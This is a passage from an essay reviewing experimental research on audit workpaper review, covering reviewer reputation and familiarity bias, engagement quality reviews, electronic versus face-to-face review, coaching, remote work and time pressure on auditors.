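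The average managers had some reason to consider the writer's reputation, because a memo doesn't show everything its writer did, and an outstanding senior is more likely to have done the unseen work well. That is a good reason to check the work less, but not to think the memo itself is better written or argued. Judging memos by reputation can also become circular. If a firm bases seniors' reputations partly on how managers rate their memos, a senior with an outstanding reputation can keep it with memos no better than anyone else's.

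It isn't clear why outstanding managers did better. *The Role of Tacit Knowledge in Auditor Expertise and Human Capital Development* cites the result as indirect evidence that tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people pick up on the job, makes auditors better supervisors. But a firm may call a manager outstanding for many reasons, including skill at evaluating staff.

Firms can't easily hide the preparer's identity from the reviewer, which is the part of the experiment that worked. The file has to show who did the work, the reviewer needs to know whom to send the notes to, and on a small team everyone knows who tested the unpaid bills.

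### What partners think their staff will catch

Partners seldom redo a junior auditor's test. They count on managers and seniors to have found the errors, so they need a realistic idea of how many errors those reviewers find. Messier, Owhoso and Rakovski (2008), in *Can Audit Partners Predict Subordinates' Ability to Detect Errors?*, asked partners to predict whether managers or seniors could detect specific errors, then compared the predictions with the seeded errors that managers and seniors had found.

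The partners significantly overestimated their subordinates. They predicted managers' performance more accurately than seniors', and were more accurate about mechanical errors than conceptual ones. But reviews seem to become more conceptual as auditors rise through the ranks. If that trend continues up to partners, they misjudge their staff most on the errors they are best placed to catch.

Partners were also no better at predicting whether an error would be detected when it was frequent and important than when it was rare and minor. This is surprising if partners learn from experience, since they should have had more practice with frequent errors and more reason to remember important ones.

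One possible reason is that partners get very little feedback. Suppose a file contains ten conceptual errors and the manager catches five. A partner who sees those five and thinks managers catch 80% of such errors will assume there were about six in all, and will plan the final review as if only about one remained. If nobody ever finds the other errors, the partner has no reason to revise the 80% estimate.

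Kennedy and Peecher (1997), in *Judging Auditors' Technical Knowledge*, had already found that auditors overestimate what their subordinates know. The overestimate was larger when the supervisor knew much more than the subordinate. The usual explanation is anchoring, in which people start from a convenient value and don't adjust far enough. Supervisors judging whether a subordinate knows an accounting rule may start from their own knowledge of it.

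For example, suppose a subordinate could answer 50% of a set of technical questions, and supervisors estimate that score by starting from their own and adjusting only halfway to the subordinate's. A supervisor who could answer 60% will estimate 55%, 5 points too high, while a more expert supervisor who could answer 90% will estimate 70%, 20 points too high.

This would help to explain why partners predicted managers better than they predicted seniors, because managers' knowledge is closer to the partners' own. Partners also work more directly with managers, which could produce the same result. In either case, a firm shouldn't assume that its most knowledgeable people are the best judges of how much they can safely leave to others.

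### Feedback on colleagues' accuracy

Auditing standards require auditors to assess their colleagues' competence. The first of two related studies in *Improving Assessments of Another Auditor's Competence* (2009) examined which anchors audit seniors used when they assessed subordinates and peers. Seniors used their own competence and other anchors, which varied with how well they knew the colleague.

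The second study tested outcome feedback, which was information about either the particular colleague's actual performance or the average performance of a group. Individual feedback reduced overconfidence when the assessor had worked with the colleague before. When the colleague was unfamiliar, only group feedback did.

Individual feedback failed with strangers, even though a person's own results should be the most relevant information about them. A possible explanation is that assessors have no beliefs about a stranger in particular, so they start from their beliefs about auditors in general. An assessor who believes that most auditors find 80% of errors can dismiss one stranger's 50% as a bad day. Learning that the average is 55% corrects that belief. With a familiar colleague, the assessor starts from a belief about that person, so that person's own results correct it.

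If this is right, a manager who takes over an unfamiliar team needs to know how often seniors in general miss errors, while a manager who has worked with the same senior for three years needs to know how often that senior misses them. Firms can't get either figure from finished audits, but they could get both by having staff review training files with deliberately planted errors.

### When knowing the preparer helps

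Working with a preparer also teaches a reviewer what that person does well and badly, and there is evidence that this knowledge can improve a review. *The effects of familiarity with the preparer and task complexity* (Asare and McDaniel, 1996) compared reviewers who were familiar with the preparer with reviewers who were not, on a routine task and a complex one.

They distinguished two kinds of error that auditors can make when testing a sample. A classification error is a wrong decision about one of the sampled items, such as Sam deciding that an invoice belongs to the new year when it belongs to the old one. A conclusion error is a wrong conclusion about everything the sample was supposed to represent, such as deciding that Madison's unpaid bills as a whole are correct when they aren't.

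Reviewers of unfamiliar preparers redid more of the preparer's work but did not find more classification errors. Reviewers of familiar preparers found more of the conclusion errors on the complex task, but there was no difference on the routine task. Reviewers of familiar preparers did better on the complex task than on the routine one, while reviewers of unfamiliar preparers did better on the routine task.

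The extra work therefore achieved little. If one reviewer redoes 20 items and finds two errors, and another redoes ten and also finds two, the second reviewer has either chosen better items or been luckier. The first has also used time and attention that could have gone into assessing the conclusion. This may not matter on a routine task, because the conclusion follows almost automatically from the items. But on a complex task, a reviewer can confirm every item and still miss that the sample doesn't support the conclusion.

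This explanation doesn't account for why reviewers of familiar preparers did worse on the routine task than on the complex one. They may have relaxed when a colleague they knew was doing something easy, which would be mild over-reliance. Even so, they performed about as well as the reviewers of strangers, who redid more of the work.

In *Reviewing the literature on audit teams*, Cameran, Ditillo and Pettinicchio (2026) see a contradiction between Tan and Jamal's findings and those of Favere-Marchesi (2006). In Favere-Marchesi's experiment, familiarity with the preparer, together with a face-to-face discussion after the review, improved the team's performance. Asare and McDaniel's results on the complex task also suggest that familiarity helps.

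I think most of the contradiction arises because the experiments compared and measured different things. Tan and Jamal had managers evaluate seniors from their own teams, and compared seniors who had good reputations with seniors who had ordinary ones, rather than colleagues with strangers. They also measured how highly managers rated a memo, while Asare and McDaniel measured how many errors reviewers found. A manager can rate a favourite senior's memo too generously and still notice that its conclusion is wrong.

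Reputation and familiarity also give a reviewer different information. A manager who knows only that Sam is "outstanding" has a reason to trust everything Sam does, while one who knows that Sam copies figures carefully but jumps to conclusions can skip the figures and spend the time on the conclusions. Familiarity probably helps most when it is this specific. But the auditors in the 2009 study were overconfident even about colleagues they had worked with, until they saw those colleagues' results.

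### Correcting for a bias the reviewer knows about

Reviewers sometimes have a specific reason to distrust a preparer's judgment. For example, if a preparer mentions that the client's controller is an old friend, the reviewer can allow for this when reading the workpaper. In *How Audit Reviewers Respond to an Audit Preparer's Affective Bias*, Frank and Hoffman (2015) tested whether reviewers do so. This was the experiment with 119 managers and senior managers that Bloomberg BNA reported on.

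The client in the case made electronic components. Its main competitor had developed a prototype that might be technically better and would sell for about 20% less, so the client might have to write down its inventory, meaning reduce the recorded value of its unsold goods. Some reviewers saw a preparer's judgment that no write-down was necessary, while others saw a recommendation to write off $1.2 million. Both judgments appeared inconsistent with the evidence in the workpapers.

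Half of the reviewers also learned how the preparer felt about the controller. The preparer who wanted no write-down had liked the controller at a previous company, and the preparer who wanted the large one had found the controller arrogant and unpleasant. The American Accounting Association's *Audit reviews aren't as effective as generally thought* gives the average write-downs that the reviewers recommended:

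| Preparer's recommendation | Reviewers who didn't know the preparer's feelings | Reviewers who knew |
|---|---|---|
| No write-down | $119,200 | $42,000 |
| $1.2 million | $183,103 | $357,333 |

Reviewers who knew about the feelings moved towards the preparer's figure, when they should have moved away from it. The two recommendations were $1.2 million apart. Among reviewers who didn't know about the feelings, the averages differed by about $64,000 (5% of that gap), and the preparer's judgment had no significant influence. Among those who knew, the averages differed by about $315,000 (26%).

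Reviewers probably knew that personal feelings could bias a preparer's judgment. In a supplementary experiment with 40 experienced auditors, 38 thought there was at least some chance of such bias, and 27 put the chance at 50% or more.

Frank and Hoffman explain the result with psychologist Daniel Wegner's "ironic rebound effect". When people try to ignore information, part of their mind keeps checking whether they are succeeding, which draws their attention back to it. Jurors told to disregard evidence can end up paying more attention to it. The effect should be stronger when people don't know how much to discount, and a reviewer can't work out from a preparer's dislike of a controller whether to subtract $100,000 or $1 million.

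There are other possible explanations. Frank and Hoffman suggest that reviewers may also come to share the preparer's feelings about the controller. Or reviewers might treat an unpleasant controller as a less honest one. The researchers tried to prevent this inference by placing the relationship at a different company and describing the client's staff as competent, but a reviewer could reasonably expect a person's character to stay the same when they change jobs. An experiment could separate these explanations by telling reviewers about the preparer's feelings without showing them the preparer's figure. If their estimates still moved, the cause could not be an attempt to ignore the figure.

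This result seems hard to reconcile with Tan and Yip-Ow's finding that reviewers relied less on a memo that emphasised one side. This may be because a slanted memo shows the reviewer what to correct. A reviewer who sees that the memo plays down a customer's late payments can give those payments more weight, whereas knowing only that the preparer disliked someone doesn't point to anything specific to correct. As Tan and Trotman found with stylization, preparers' and reviewers' habits can interact to produce losses as well as gains.

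Hoffman advises reviewers to ask what the preparer would probably have concluded from the evidence alone. This gives reviewers a task other than ignoring the preparer's number, but the experiment didn't test it. Reviewers could also write down their own figure before looking at the preparer's, so they could at least see how far they had moved from it.

### Does a fresh partner judge differently?

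The second partner, who reviews the audit from outside the team, should be less exposed to these problems. The PCAOB's standard gives this partner some room for independent judgment. The partner evaluates how the team assessed and responded to the significant risks it identified, including fraud, and to any others the partner notices during the review.

Audit firms often fall short in their engagement quality reviews. According to The Trusted Professional's *PCAOB Staff Report Finds Widespread Flaws in Engagement Quality Reviews*, 42% of the firms that the PCAOB inspected in 2022 received a quality control criticism about these reviews, up from 37% in 2020. These figures count firms, so they don't measure the share of individual reviews that missed something.

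A second partner also becomes less critical after reviewing the same client for several years. In *The Impact of Continuity on Concurring Partner Reviews*, Favere-Marchesi and Emby (2005) asked audit partners to act as second reviewers on a question about goodwill. Goodwill is the amount by which the price of an acquired business exceeded the value of its identifiable assets, and a company has to reduce it if the business turns out to be worth less. Partners assigned the role of returning reviewer were less likely than those new to the client to conclude that the goodwill had lost value.

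Returning reviewers may be more lenient because they approved last year's figure, and cutting it now can feel like admitting a mistake. They may also find the client's reasons more convincing the second time, having already accepted them once. A firm would want the new reviewers' strictness if engagement partners tend to be too lenient, but stricter judgments aren't necessarily correct.

Firms have also differed in how closely the second partner works with the team. Epps and Messier (2007), in *Engagement Quality Reviews*, compared the written guidance of six major firms before the PCAOB issued its standard. The firms differed in how they assigned the second partner and in how involved that partner was, both in planning the audit and while it was under way. A second partner who is involved early can stop a bad plan before the team carries it out, but may later find it harder to criticise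 that plan.

Social distance seems to matter less than one might think. *Are Engagement Quality Reviews Really Objective?* (Jones, Strand Norman and Rose, 2011) reports an experiment in which second reviewers considered an engagement partner's decision about a contingent liability, a possible debt that depends on a future event such as the outcome of a lawsuit. Some reviewers came from the partner's own office, and others from the firm's national office, with no ties to the partner. The researchers expected reviewers with ties to be more accepting of the decision.

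Both groups challenged the engagement partner and recommended that the client disclose the liability, which management opposed. When the liability was unlikely to materialise, reviewers from the national office were less likely to demand disclosure than those from the partner's own office. They were not necessarily less objective. American accounting rules don't generally require disclosure when the chance of a loss is remote, so these reviewers may have been following the rules more closely.

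Both groups agreed with the engagement partner on whether the client should also record the liability in its accounts. We can't tell from this agreement alone whether they deferred or the partner was right on that point.

More recent evidence is less reassuring. *Does Client Acquisition Impair the Objectivity of Engagement Partners* (Chan, Duh and Tan, 2024) reports two experiments with experienced audit partners. In the first, engagement partners who had also been the firm's contact person when it was winning the client tended to make judgments that favoured the client. The other experiment tested whether second partners allowed for this tendency when they knew that the engagement partner had played both roles.

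Second partners' judgments did not depend on whether the engagement partner had helped to win the client, and Chan and colleagues suggest that second partners may even be motivated to favour the engagement partner. Unlike Frank and Hoffman's reviewers, these partners did not lean further towards the biased judgment, but they didn't correct for the bias when they knew its source either. A firm worried about this bias would therefore do better to have someone else lead the audit than to tell the second partner who won the client.

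## Does it matter how and when a review is done?

Once a firm has decided who will review Sam's work, it has to decide how and when. The senior could go through the search for unrecorded liabilities with Sam in person, or read it in another city and email the review notes. The notes could reach Sam the next day, or three weeks later when Sam is busy with another client. Experiments suggest that these choices affect how carefully preparers work, how well they correct their mistakes, and how good the reviewer's judgment is.

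### Expecting a meeting or an email

By the early 2000s, email and electronic workpapers let reviewers work without visiting the client's office, so researchers began to ask whether the form of a review matters as well as the expectation of one. Brazel, Agoglia and Hatfield (2004), in *Electronic versus face-to-face review*, compared preparers who expected to meet their reviewer with those who expected an electronic review and those who expected no review.

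Preparers who expected a review meeting felt more accountable, were more concerned with doing an effective audit, and made better judgments. They were also less efficient, and last year's workpapers influenced them less. Preparers who expected an electronic review generally did not differ from those who expected no review.

Last year's file shows what the team tested and how it wrote up the results. A preparer who copies it saves time but may repeat an old mistake or miss a change in the client's business. If one of Madison's suppliers changed its shipping terms, for example, last year's reasoning about which year a bill belongs to could now be wrong. A former senior manager who rated review notes for *Coaching Today's Auditors* considered unthinking copying a sign of poor judgment, and possibly a sign that the auditor had signed off on work without doing it.

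Brazel and colleagues explain their results with the Heuristic-Systematic Model. According to this psychological theory, people rely on rules of thumb until they want more confidence than those rules can give them, and then they think the evidence through. Preparers who will have to answer questions on the spot have more reason to want that confidence in advance than preparers who will get the questions by email and can look up the answers later.

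Another possible explanation is that preparers assumed a reviewer who didn't come in person would read less closely, especially when electronic review was new. In that case, a firm could get much of the benefit of a meeting by showing preparers that its electronic reviewers are thorough. Electronic review may also have an effect that the experiment didn't detect. If auditors carry over careful habits from their jobs, as Kennedy suggested, even the group without a review would have worked carefully, which would make an effect harder to detect.

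Duh and colleagues made the two kinds of review more alike. They told all their auditors that a manager would ask questions and that they would have to give reasons, either in person or by email. Auditors in the face-to-face group still felt more accountable, at 7.42 on a ten-point scale against 6.65 for the email group. The face-to-face auditors had slanted the evidence they listed heavily towards their manager's known attitude. Email reduced the slant:

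| Manager's attitude to the client's explanation | Supporting items, face to face | Supporting items, email | Opposing items, face to face | Opposing items, email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.85 | 0.69 | 2.46 | 0.92 |
| Unknown | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.92 | 1.50 |
| Trusting | 2.85 | 1.38 | 0.08 | 0.38 |

With email, the difference in opposing evidence between auditors with sceptical managers and those with trusting managers fell from about 2.4 items to 0.5. Duh and colleagues see this as an advantage of email because it puts less pressure on auditors to select evidence that suits the manager.

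However, most of the narrowing came from auditors with a sceptical manager, who listed 12 opposing items in total when they expected an email and 32 when they expected a meeting. Auditors with a trusting manager, who had the most reason to look harder for opposing evidence, listed five with email and one with a meeting. Across all groups, auditors listed about two items each when they expected an email and about three when they expected a meeting. Email therefore seems to have made the lists less one-sided mainly by making them shorter.

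Whether the review was by email or face to face also made little difference to the auditors' conclusions. Under email review, auditors with a trusting manager rated the client's explanation about 0.9 points higher than those with a sceptical manager, compared with 1.1 points face to face. The researchers ran the two kinds of review in separate training sessions, so other differences between the sessions may have contributed to the results.

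These experiments mainly concern how well preparers do a given task. The form of review might also change which audit steps preparers choose to carry out. Payne, Ramsay and Bamber (2010) studied both effects in *The Effect of Alternative Types of Review on Auditors' Procedures and Performance*.

### Can the reviewer make up for weaker workpapers?

Agoglia, Hatfield and Brazel (2009), in *The Effects of Audit Review Format on Review Team Judgments*, tested whether reviewers correct for any drop in the quality of preparers' work when preparers expect an electronic review. They matched preparers with reviewers, so that each reviewer judged a workpaper that a real auditor had written. Electronic review generally led to lower-quality documentation, and often to worse judgments by the reviewers.

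The researchers traced the reviewers' worse judgments to what they call a documentation quality assessment gap, the difference between how good a workpaper is and how good the reviewer thinks it is. Weak documentation therefore does the most harm when reviewers overrate it. If a memo deserves 4 out of 10, a reviewer who gives it a 4 will ask for more evidence before relying on it, while one who gives it a 7 will rely on it too much.

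In an earlier conference version of the paper, Agoglia and colleagues wrote that reviewers working electronically could not recognise and compensate for the weaker documentation. In the more cautious published version, they describe doing so as a greater burden under electronic review, one that often led to worse judgments. Giving reviewers more time might help if they can see the weakness with more effort, but telling them to be careful will achieve little if they can't see it at all.

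The evidence that the gap explains the worse judgments is also weaker than the evidence that the form of review matters, because the researchers varied the form of review but not the size of the gap. A careless reviewer might overrate a memo and also misjudge the account, without the first mistake causing the second.

Comparing files from real audits wouldn't show which form of review catches more errors, because reviewers choose the form partly according to their workload and the risk of a misstatement. If they review the lowest-risk accounts electronically, those files could contain fewer errors even if electronic review is worse at catching them.

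Electronic review also moved the workpapers from paper to a screen, which may have its own effects. *Process explanations for performance differences in paper and electronic workpaper review environments* (Bible, 1999) analysed what reviewers said aloud as they worked. Reviewers who judged accurately on a screen relied more on short-term memory and elaborated more on what they read than those who judged accurately on paper. Accuracy on a screen therefore seemed to take more mental effort.

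Reviewers using paper also did more to check that amounts and other information agreed between workpapers. This check matters in a search like Sam's, where the same invoice can appear in a list of payments, a list of unpaid bills and the supporting documents. Bible warned that reviewers using electronic workpapers might neglect this check unless the software did it for them.

Duh and colleagues describe a later study by Rosman and colleagues (2007), in which successful reviewers of electronic files spent less effort navigating the file and more thinking about what they had found. Better software may have removed some of the difficulties that Bible saw in 1999, but preparers would still be affected by knowing that they won't have to face the reviewer.

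### What happens after the reviewer writes a note

Noticing an error improves the audit only if someone then fixes it. Most seeded-error experiments stop when the reviewer writes a review note. In *Closing the Loop*, Lambert and Agoglia (2011) studied the next stage, in which preparers respond to the notes and mark them as resolved.

The researchers varied how promptly the review came and how the reviewer worded the reason for each request. For example, a senior who asks Sam to find out when a delivery arrived could explain that the date may change the conclusion about Madison's unpaid bills, or that the workpaper needs to include the date. Sam has to do the same thing in both cases, but the first reason concerns the conclusion and the second concerns the documentation.

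Preparers put in significantly less effort when the review was delayed. The wording of the reason affected their effort and performance when the review was timely. Lambert reported in *Closing review notes*, the dissertation behind the article, that preparers found errors best when a timely review came with reasons that focused on the conclusion. A firm that trains reviewers to write better notes may therefore gain little if the notes arrive late.

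Delay also led to more over-documentation. The dissertation's blunter description of this behaviour includes preparers recording work they had not performed. This can be worse than leaving a note unanswered, because it makes the workpaper look more complete than it is. A manager who checks only whether every note has a reply would approve the workpaper.

The number of errors a review corrects depends on the preparer's follow-through as well as the reviewer's queries. Suppose, using invented figures, that a reviewer queries 50% of the errors in a file and the preparer properly resolves 90% of those queries. The review then corrects 45% of the errors. If a delay reduces the share of queries properly resolved to 60%, the review corrects only 30%. The loss would be the same if the reviewer had queried only one-third of the errors and the preparer had still resolved 90% of the queries, but a firm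 that looked only at the review notes would not see the loss caused by the delay.

Delaying a review could reduce preparers' effort for several reasons. They may have forgotten the details and moved on to other work, or they may take the delay as a sign that the reviewer doesn't care much about the answers. Reminding them of the details would help with the first problem but not the second.

Review can also come too early. In Wilks's experiment, auditors who learned the partner's view before evaluating the evidence judged the evidence to be more consistent with that view. A reviewer can still respond quickly to finished work while withholding an opinion until the preparer has weighed the evidence, but this is harder when review happens in real time.

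The tone of a note can also affect how preparers respond. The American Accounting Association's *How Do Reviewers’ Goal Framing and Novice Auditors’ Receptivity to Negative Feedback* summarises a study in which novice auditors received criticism that emphasised either what they could learn or how well they were performing. Novices who were generally open to feedback performed well either way, but those who were less open did better when the reviewer emphasised learning.

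Emphasising performance could also lead auditors, especially the less receptive novices, to sign off steps they have not finished (ghost ticking). A reviewer who doesn't know how a preparer takes criticism therefore has good reason to emphasise learning.

### Do reviewers who coach find more errors?

A reviewer who wants preparers to learn has to spend time explaining, which might distract from finding mistakes. *Coaching Today's Auditors* tested this in an experiment with 132 seniors, using the Madison file and varying where Sam worked and whether Sam was likely to return.

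Seniors felt professionally closer to Sam when Sam worked in their own office (3.35 on a seven-point scale) than when Sam worked abroad (2.10). They also expected to benefit more from coaching Sam if Sam was likely to return (6.83 out of 10, against 5.89 otherwise). Seniors who felt closer to Sam or expected more benefit were more inclined to make the review useful to Sam, and those who were more inclined put more coaching in their notes.

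The seniors were more inclined to help a local Sam because they identified more closely with Sam. They were also much more likely to expect to meet a local Sam in person, but neither this expectation nor their view of Sam's competence explained the difference. If this holds on real audits, video calls won't get colleagues abroad the same coaching unless the calls also make the reviewer feel closer to them.

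The experiment in the published version of the paper, described in NC State's *Senior Staff Give More Constructive Feedback When They Think They'll Work With* (2024), used 136 seniors and four seeded errors. Joe Brazel, who worked on both this experiment and the 2004 one, said that the likelihood of working together again had the biggest effect. Seniors who didn't expect Sam back sometimes corrected a mistake without telling Sam. That fixes the file, but Sam may make the same mistake at the next client. This could happen often. *Coaching Today's Auditors* cites a study in which people who had not been on the team the year before charged about half of an audit's hours.

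Seniors who coached more found more of the seeded errors. In the working paper's statistical model, a senior whose coaching score was one standard deviation higher found 0.35 standard deviations more errors. The researchers did not assign how much each senior coached, so the published paper's abstract describes more coaching as "associated with" finding more errors.

The link between coaching and finding errors is harder to interpret because the researchers measured both from the same notes. Two raters scored each senior's notes for coaching, and the researchers counted the errors mentioned in them. Seniors with higher coaching scores also wrote more and took longer. A senior who writes a lot has more chances to look like a good coach and to mention an error, even if coaching doesn't help find errors.

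Coaching might also help the reviewer notice errors. A senior who explains to Sam why an expense belongs partly to the following year has to work out the reasoning, and might then notice other entries that don't fit. But Ballou found that reviewers told to write notes were more likely to wrongly accept a client's explanation, perhaps because the notes took up their attention. Researchers could find out which effect is larger by instructing a random half of the reviewers to coach, then using something other than the notes to measure how many errors each group noticed.

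The experiment also casts doubt on whether repeatedly reviewing a test makes someone better at reviewing it. Seniors with more general audit experience and more reviewing experience found more errors. But once the researchers controlled for both kinds of experience, seniors who had previously reviewed a search for unrecorded liabilities found fewer errors than those who hadn't. The researchers suggest that familiarity may have made them overconfident.

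### Remote teams and review by video

Brazel and colleagues' 2004 study looked at electronic review by email and online workpapers. Since 2020, audit teams have also met by video, which lets a reviewer in another city question a preparer live. A video review should keep much of the benefit of a meeting if the 2004 results arose because preparers expected to answer questions on the spot, and a phone call might too. Video would keep less of that benefit if the results arose because preparers expected to be in the same room as the reviewer.

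Carrasco gives some reason to think that physical presence matters. Students who had prepared similar work found more mechanical errors when a manager was in the room, even though they knew the manager would not review their work. But sitting near a manager while working is different from expecting to meet one afterwards, so this result is only weak evidence about video review.

Saucedo and Moolani (2025) report in *How Interactive Dynamics in Audit Workpaper Reviews Drive Quality and Growth* that, in a survey of 215 auditors, 92% of reviewers and 97% of preparers preferred to discuss review notes face to face rather than by phone, email, video or other means. Ater and colleagues published the survey in 2019, before the pandemic made video meetings routine, so some respondents might answer differently now.

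Reviewers and preparers also gave different reasons. Reviewers were more likely to believe that meeting in person was an effective way to discuss the notes and help people learn. Preparers mainly wanted to avoid sending questions and answers back and forth, and a video call would avoid that too.

In the experiment by Kent and colleagues, however, partners' judgments moved further towards their staff's after a discussion than after an exchange of written answers. A video call that gives the reviewer a better understanding of the work could therefore also make their judgment less independent than an email would.

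Remote work can also delay feedback. *How remote work affected early-career auditors* (Journal of Accountancy, 2023) draws on three accounting professors' interviews with six experienced auditors at large firms about working remotely during the pandemic. The auditors said that feedback could come late and that it was hard to tell when junior staff were stuck. One senior described assigning work to a first-year auditor, getting absorbed in other tasks, and realising two hours later that the auditor had probably needed help.

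One benefit was that junior auditors could listen in on video meetings with clients that they would not have attended in person, sometimes because the room was too small. The researchers interviewed six supervisors, too few to show how common any of this was, and did not interview any junior auditors.

Having a supervisor nearby helps only if the supervisor is good at coaching. Andiola, Bedard and Kremin (2021), in *Coaching Quality and Subordinate Work Attitudes in the Multiple Supervisor Audit Context*, asked auditors about the coaching they had received from three supervisors. Differences in quality reflected a lack of presence among the better coaches and a lack of ability among the weaker ones. Returning to the office might therefore improve the coaching of supervisors who already do it well, but the others would need training.

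A few researchers have looked at how remote work affects whole audits. The University of Waterloo's *Audit process can suffer because of physical dispersion of team members* argues that coaching and review start to break down when there is more distance and less trust between reviewers and preparers. This argument is based on earlier research, not on new measurements of remote teams.

*The Effectiveness and Efficiency of Auditors’ Remote Work during COVID-19* found that audit quality declined in the first months of the pandemic. Companies also became significantly more likely to file their annual reports late while the American securities regulator was offering a one-time 45-day extension. The study used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in outcomes for a group affected by an event with the change for a comparison group.

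Hsieh, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that remote auditing harmed audit quality less when the client's workforce was better with technology. The difference was larger for clients outside the auditor's local area and for clients of the Big Four firms. The researchers measured audit quality by discretionary accruals, the part of a company's reported profit that comes from accounting estimates and that a statistical model can't explain by the company's ordinary business. Large discretionary accruals can be a sign that the auditors let managers choose convenient estimates.

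Remote review was only one of the changes in 2020. Companies' prospects became harder to estimate, and auditors had more trouble visiting warehouses and getting documents from clients who were also working from home. Hsieh and colleagues' result fits this last difficulty, since it concerns the client's skills, not the reviewer's. So we can't use the lower quality of audits in those months to judge how much worse, if at all, video review is than in-person review.

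## What does time pressure do to preparers and reviewers?

Audit teams do much of their work in a hurry because so many companies close their books on the same date. Heo, Kwon and Tan (2021) report in *Auditors' Responses to Workload Imbalance and the Impact on Audit Quality* that over 65% of listed American companies and over 90% of Korean ones have a December year-end. A firm might hope that review makes up for the hurry, either because preparers skip fewer steps when they expect a review or because the reviewer catches what they skipped.

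### Too few hours, or too little time before a deadline

Time budget pressure means being allotted fewer hours than the work needs. Suppose the firm gives Sam eight hours to search for unrecorded liabilities, and the search takes ten. Sam can do the last two hours in the evening and leave them off the timesheet. The test gets done, but the firm has a record of only eight hours, so next year's budget may be just as tight.

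Deadline pressure comes from a fixed date for finishing the work. If the partner needs the file on Friday, staff can gain time by working unpaid evenings, but only until then.

Margheim, Kelley and Pattison (2005), in *An Empirical Analysis Of The Effects Of Auditor Time Budget Pressure*, compared tight budgets with tight deadlines in a case about the audit of a small software company. In some versions, the audit firm had cut the budgeted hours by about 20% after the client negotiated a lower fee. In others, merger talks had cut the time before the deadline by about 20%. The 135 seniors and staff auditors who replied predicted how the auditors in the case would feel and behave. They expected either kind of pressure to raise stress considerably, but expected both together to raise it little more than one alone. They expected the effects on performance and shortcuts to add up, so that a team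 under both pressures would do worse than a team under only one.

Seniors, who do much of the detailed reviewing, seem to face deadline pressure more often than budget pressure. They reported this in *Survey On The Differential Effects Of Time Deadline Pressure*, by Kelly, Margheim and Pattison, and most found deadline pressure more stressful. Staff auditors reported facing both about equally often.

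### Does an expected review protect hurried work?

Asare, Trompeter and Wright (2000), in *The Effect of Accountability and Time Budgets on Auditors' Testing Strategies*, tested accountability and time budgets together. A client's gross margin, the share of its sales revenue left after the cost of the goods, had risen unexpectedly. The auditors received five possible causes and had to run tests to find the real one. The researchers randomly assigned them to have a time budget or not, and to be accountable or not to a superior whose preferences they didn't know. The effects were:

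| | Accountability | Time budget |
|---|---|---|
| Total number of tests | More | Fewer |
| Number of possible causes tested | More | No effect |
| Tests per cause | No effect | Fewer |

Accountable auditors also tested more of the causes that involved an accounting error and fewer of those that did not. Testing more causes helped auditors find the right one, so accountability improved the part of the work that mattered most in this task. The time budget did not affect that part. The loss of depth could do more harm on another task. If a single test rarely exposes a misstatement, an auditor who tests each of five causes once may wrongly clear all five.

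The study found no evidence that accountability and time budgets interacted, which counts against the hope that expecting a review protects auditors' work from time pressure. In an invented example, auditors who don't expect a review run 10 tests without a time budget and 7 with one. Auditors who expect a review run 12 without a budget. If expecting a review protected their work, a budget might reduce this only to 11. Without an interaction, the budget would reduce it to 9, the same loss of three tests.

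The accountable auditors in this example still run more tests than the others under the same budget, so the expected review is worth having. But a firm that cuts the hours can't count on the review to prevent the loss. Nor can it count on the review to add depth, because accountability had no effect on the number of tests per cause.

An interaction, the difference between two effects, is harder to detect than either factor's average effect. With four equal groups, its estimate has twice the standard error, so an experiment needs about four times as many people to detect an interaction of the same size. Asare and colleagues' result therefore doesn't rule out a modest amount of protection.

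### Which shortcuts do auditors take?

*The Effects of Time Pressure and Audit Program Structure on Audit Performance* (McDaniel, 1990) gave staff auditors between 45 and 75 minutes to do an inventory task. According to the summary in *Do Auditors' Perceptions of Materiality Change in Response to Approaching Deadlines?* (Bennett, 2012), with less time the auditors processed items less accurately and their samples were less adequate, but they were more efficient.

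Time pressure can raise the rate at which auditors work correctly while reducing the total amount they get right. If an auditor correctly processes 30 items in 75 minutes but only 24 in 45 minutes, the rate rises from 24 to 32 correct items an hour, while the number of correct items falls by a fifth. A firm that tracks only output per hour would count this as an improvement.

McDaniel also varied how closely the audit program prescribed the work. A structured program made auditors' answers more consistent, but the difference was only marginally significant when time was short. Detailed instructions may not help much if people lack the time to follow them.

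These auditors couldn't plan ahead or take work home, which they might do on a real audit. Bennett cites Solomon and Brown's (1992) warning that early experiments may have overstated the effects of time pressure for this reason.

Coram, Ng and Woodliff (2004) studied two shortcuts, accepting doubtful evidence and cutting a sample short. Nehme, Michael and Haslam (2022) report in *The impact of time budget and time deadline pressures on audit behaviour* that, in that study, time budget pressure directly affected whether auditors accepted doubtful evidence, while auditors tended to cut samples when the risk of misstatement was low. Cutting a sample in a low-risk area may be a reasonable way to save time, but accepting doubtful evidence is harder to defend, and a higher risk did not clearly deter auditors from doing it.

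Accepting weak evidence may also be harder for a reviewer to spot than testing fewer items. If Sam tests 20 payments instead of the planned 30 and records this honestly, the senior can compare the two numbers. If Sam accepts an unconvincing delivery slip, the workpaper shows the payment as tested without a problem, and the senior would have to open the slip to discover the weakness.

Auditors may also conceal what they skipped. Bennett quotes McKenna, an experienced audit professional, who wrote in 2009 that people rushing at the end of an audit do what they have time for and then "retro-justify the decision by fudging the documentation". This is one person's account, but such documentation would mislead anyone who reviews only the file.

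Otley and Pierce (1996), in *Auditor time budget pressure*, collected data from practising auditors in Ireland and found that shortcuts increased sharply when budgets seemed almost unattainable. Clients' expectations about fees, seniors' participation and the influence of the audit program all affected how attainable auditors thought a budget was.

Kelley and Margheim (1990), by contrast, found that shortcuts and unreported hours became more common as pressure rose, then declined dramatically among auditors who considered the budget impossible, according to Bennett. One possible reason is that cheating a little helps an auditor who can almost meet a budget, but not one who will miss it anyway. The two findings are compatible if most of Otley and Pierce's auditors had budgets that were very tight but achievable. In that case, a budget that is slightly too small may do more harm than an impossible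 one, which auditors have more reason to challenge openly.

Seniors, who review the staff's work, take shortcuts too. Nehme and colleagues report Otley and Pierce's finding that teams would meet their budgets far less often if seniors didn't take shortcuts and underreport their hours. In Nehme and colleagues' own survey of auditors at the Big Four firms in Britain, experienced auditors tended to blame their juniors for this kind of behaviour. A senior who shares that view may watch Sam closely for shortcuts without considering whether they took any in their own review.

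### When pressure sharpens attention

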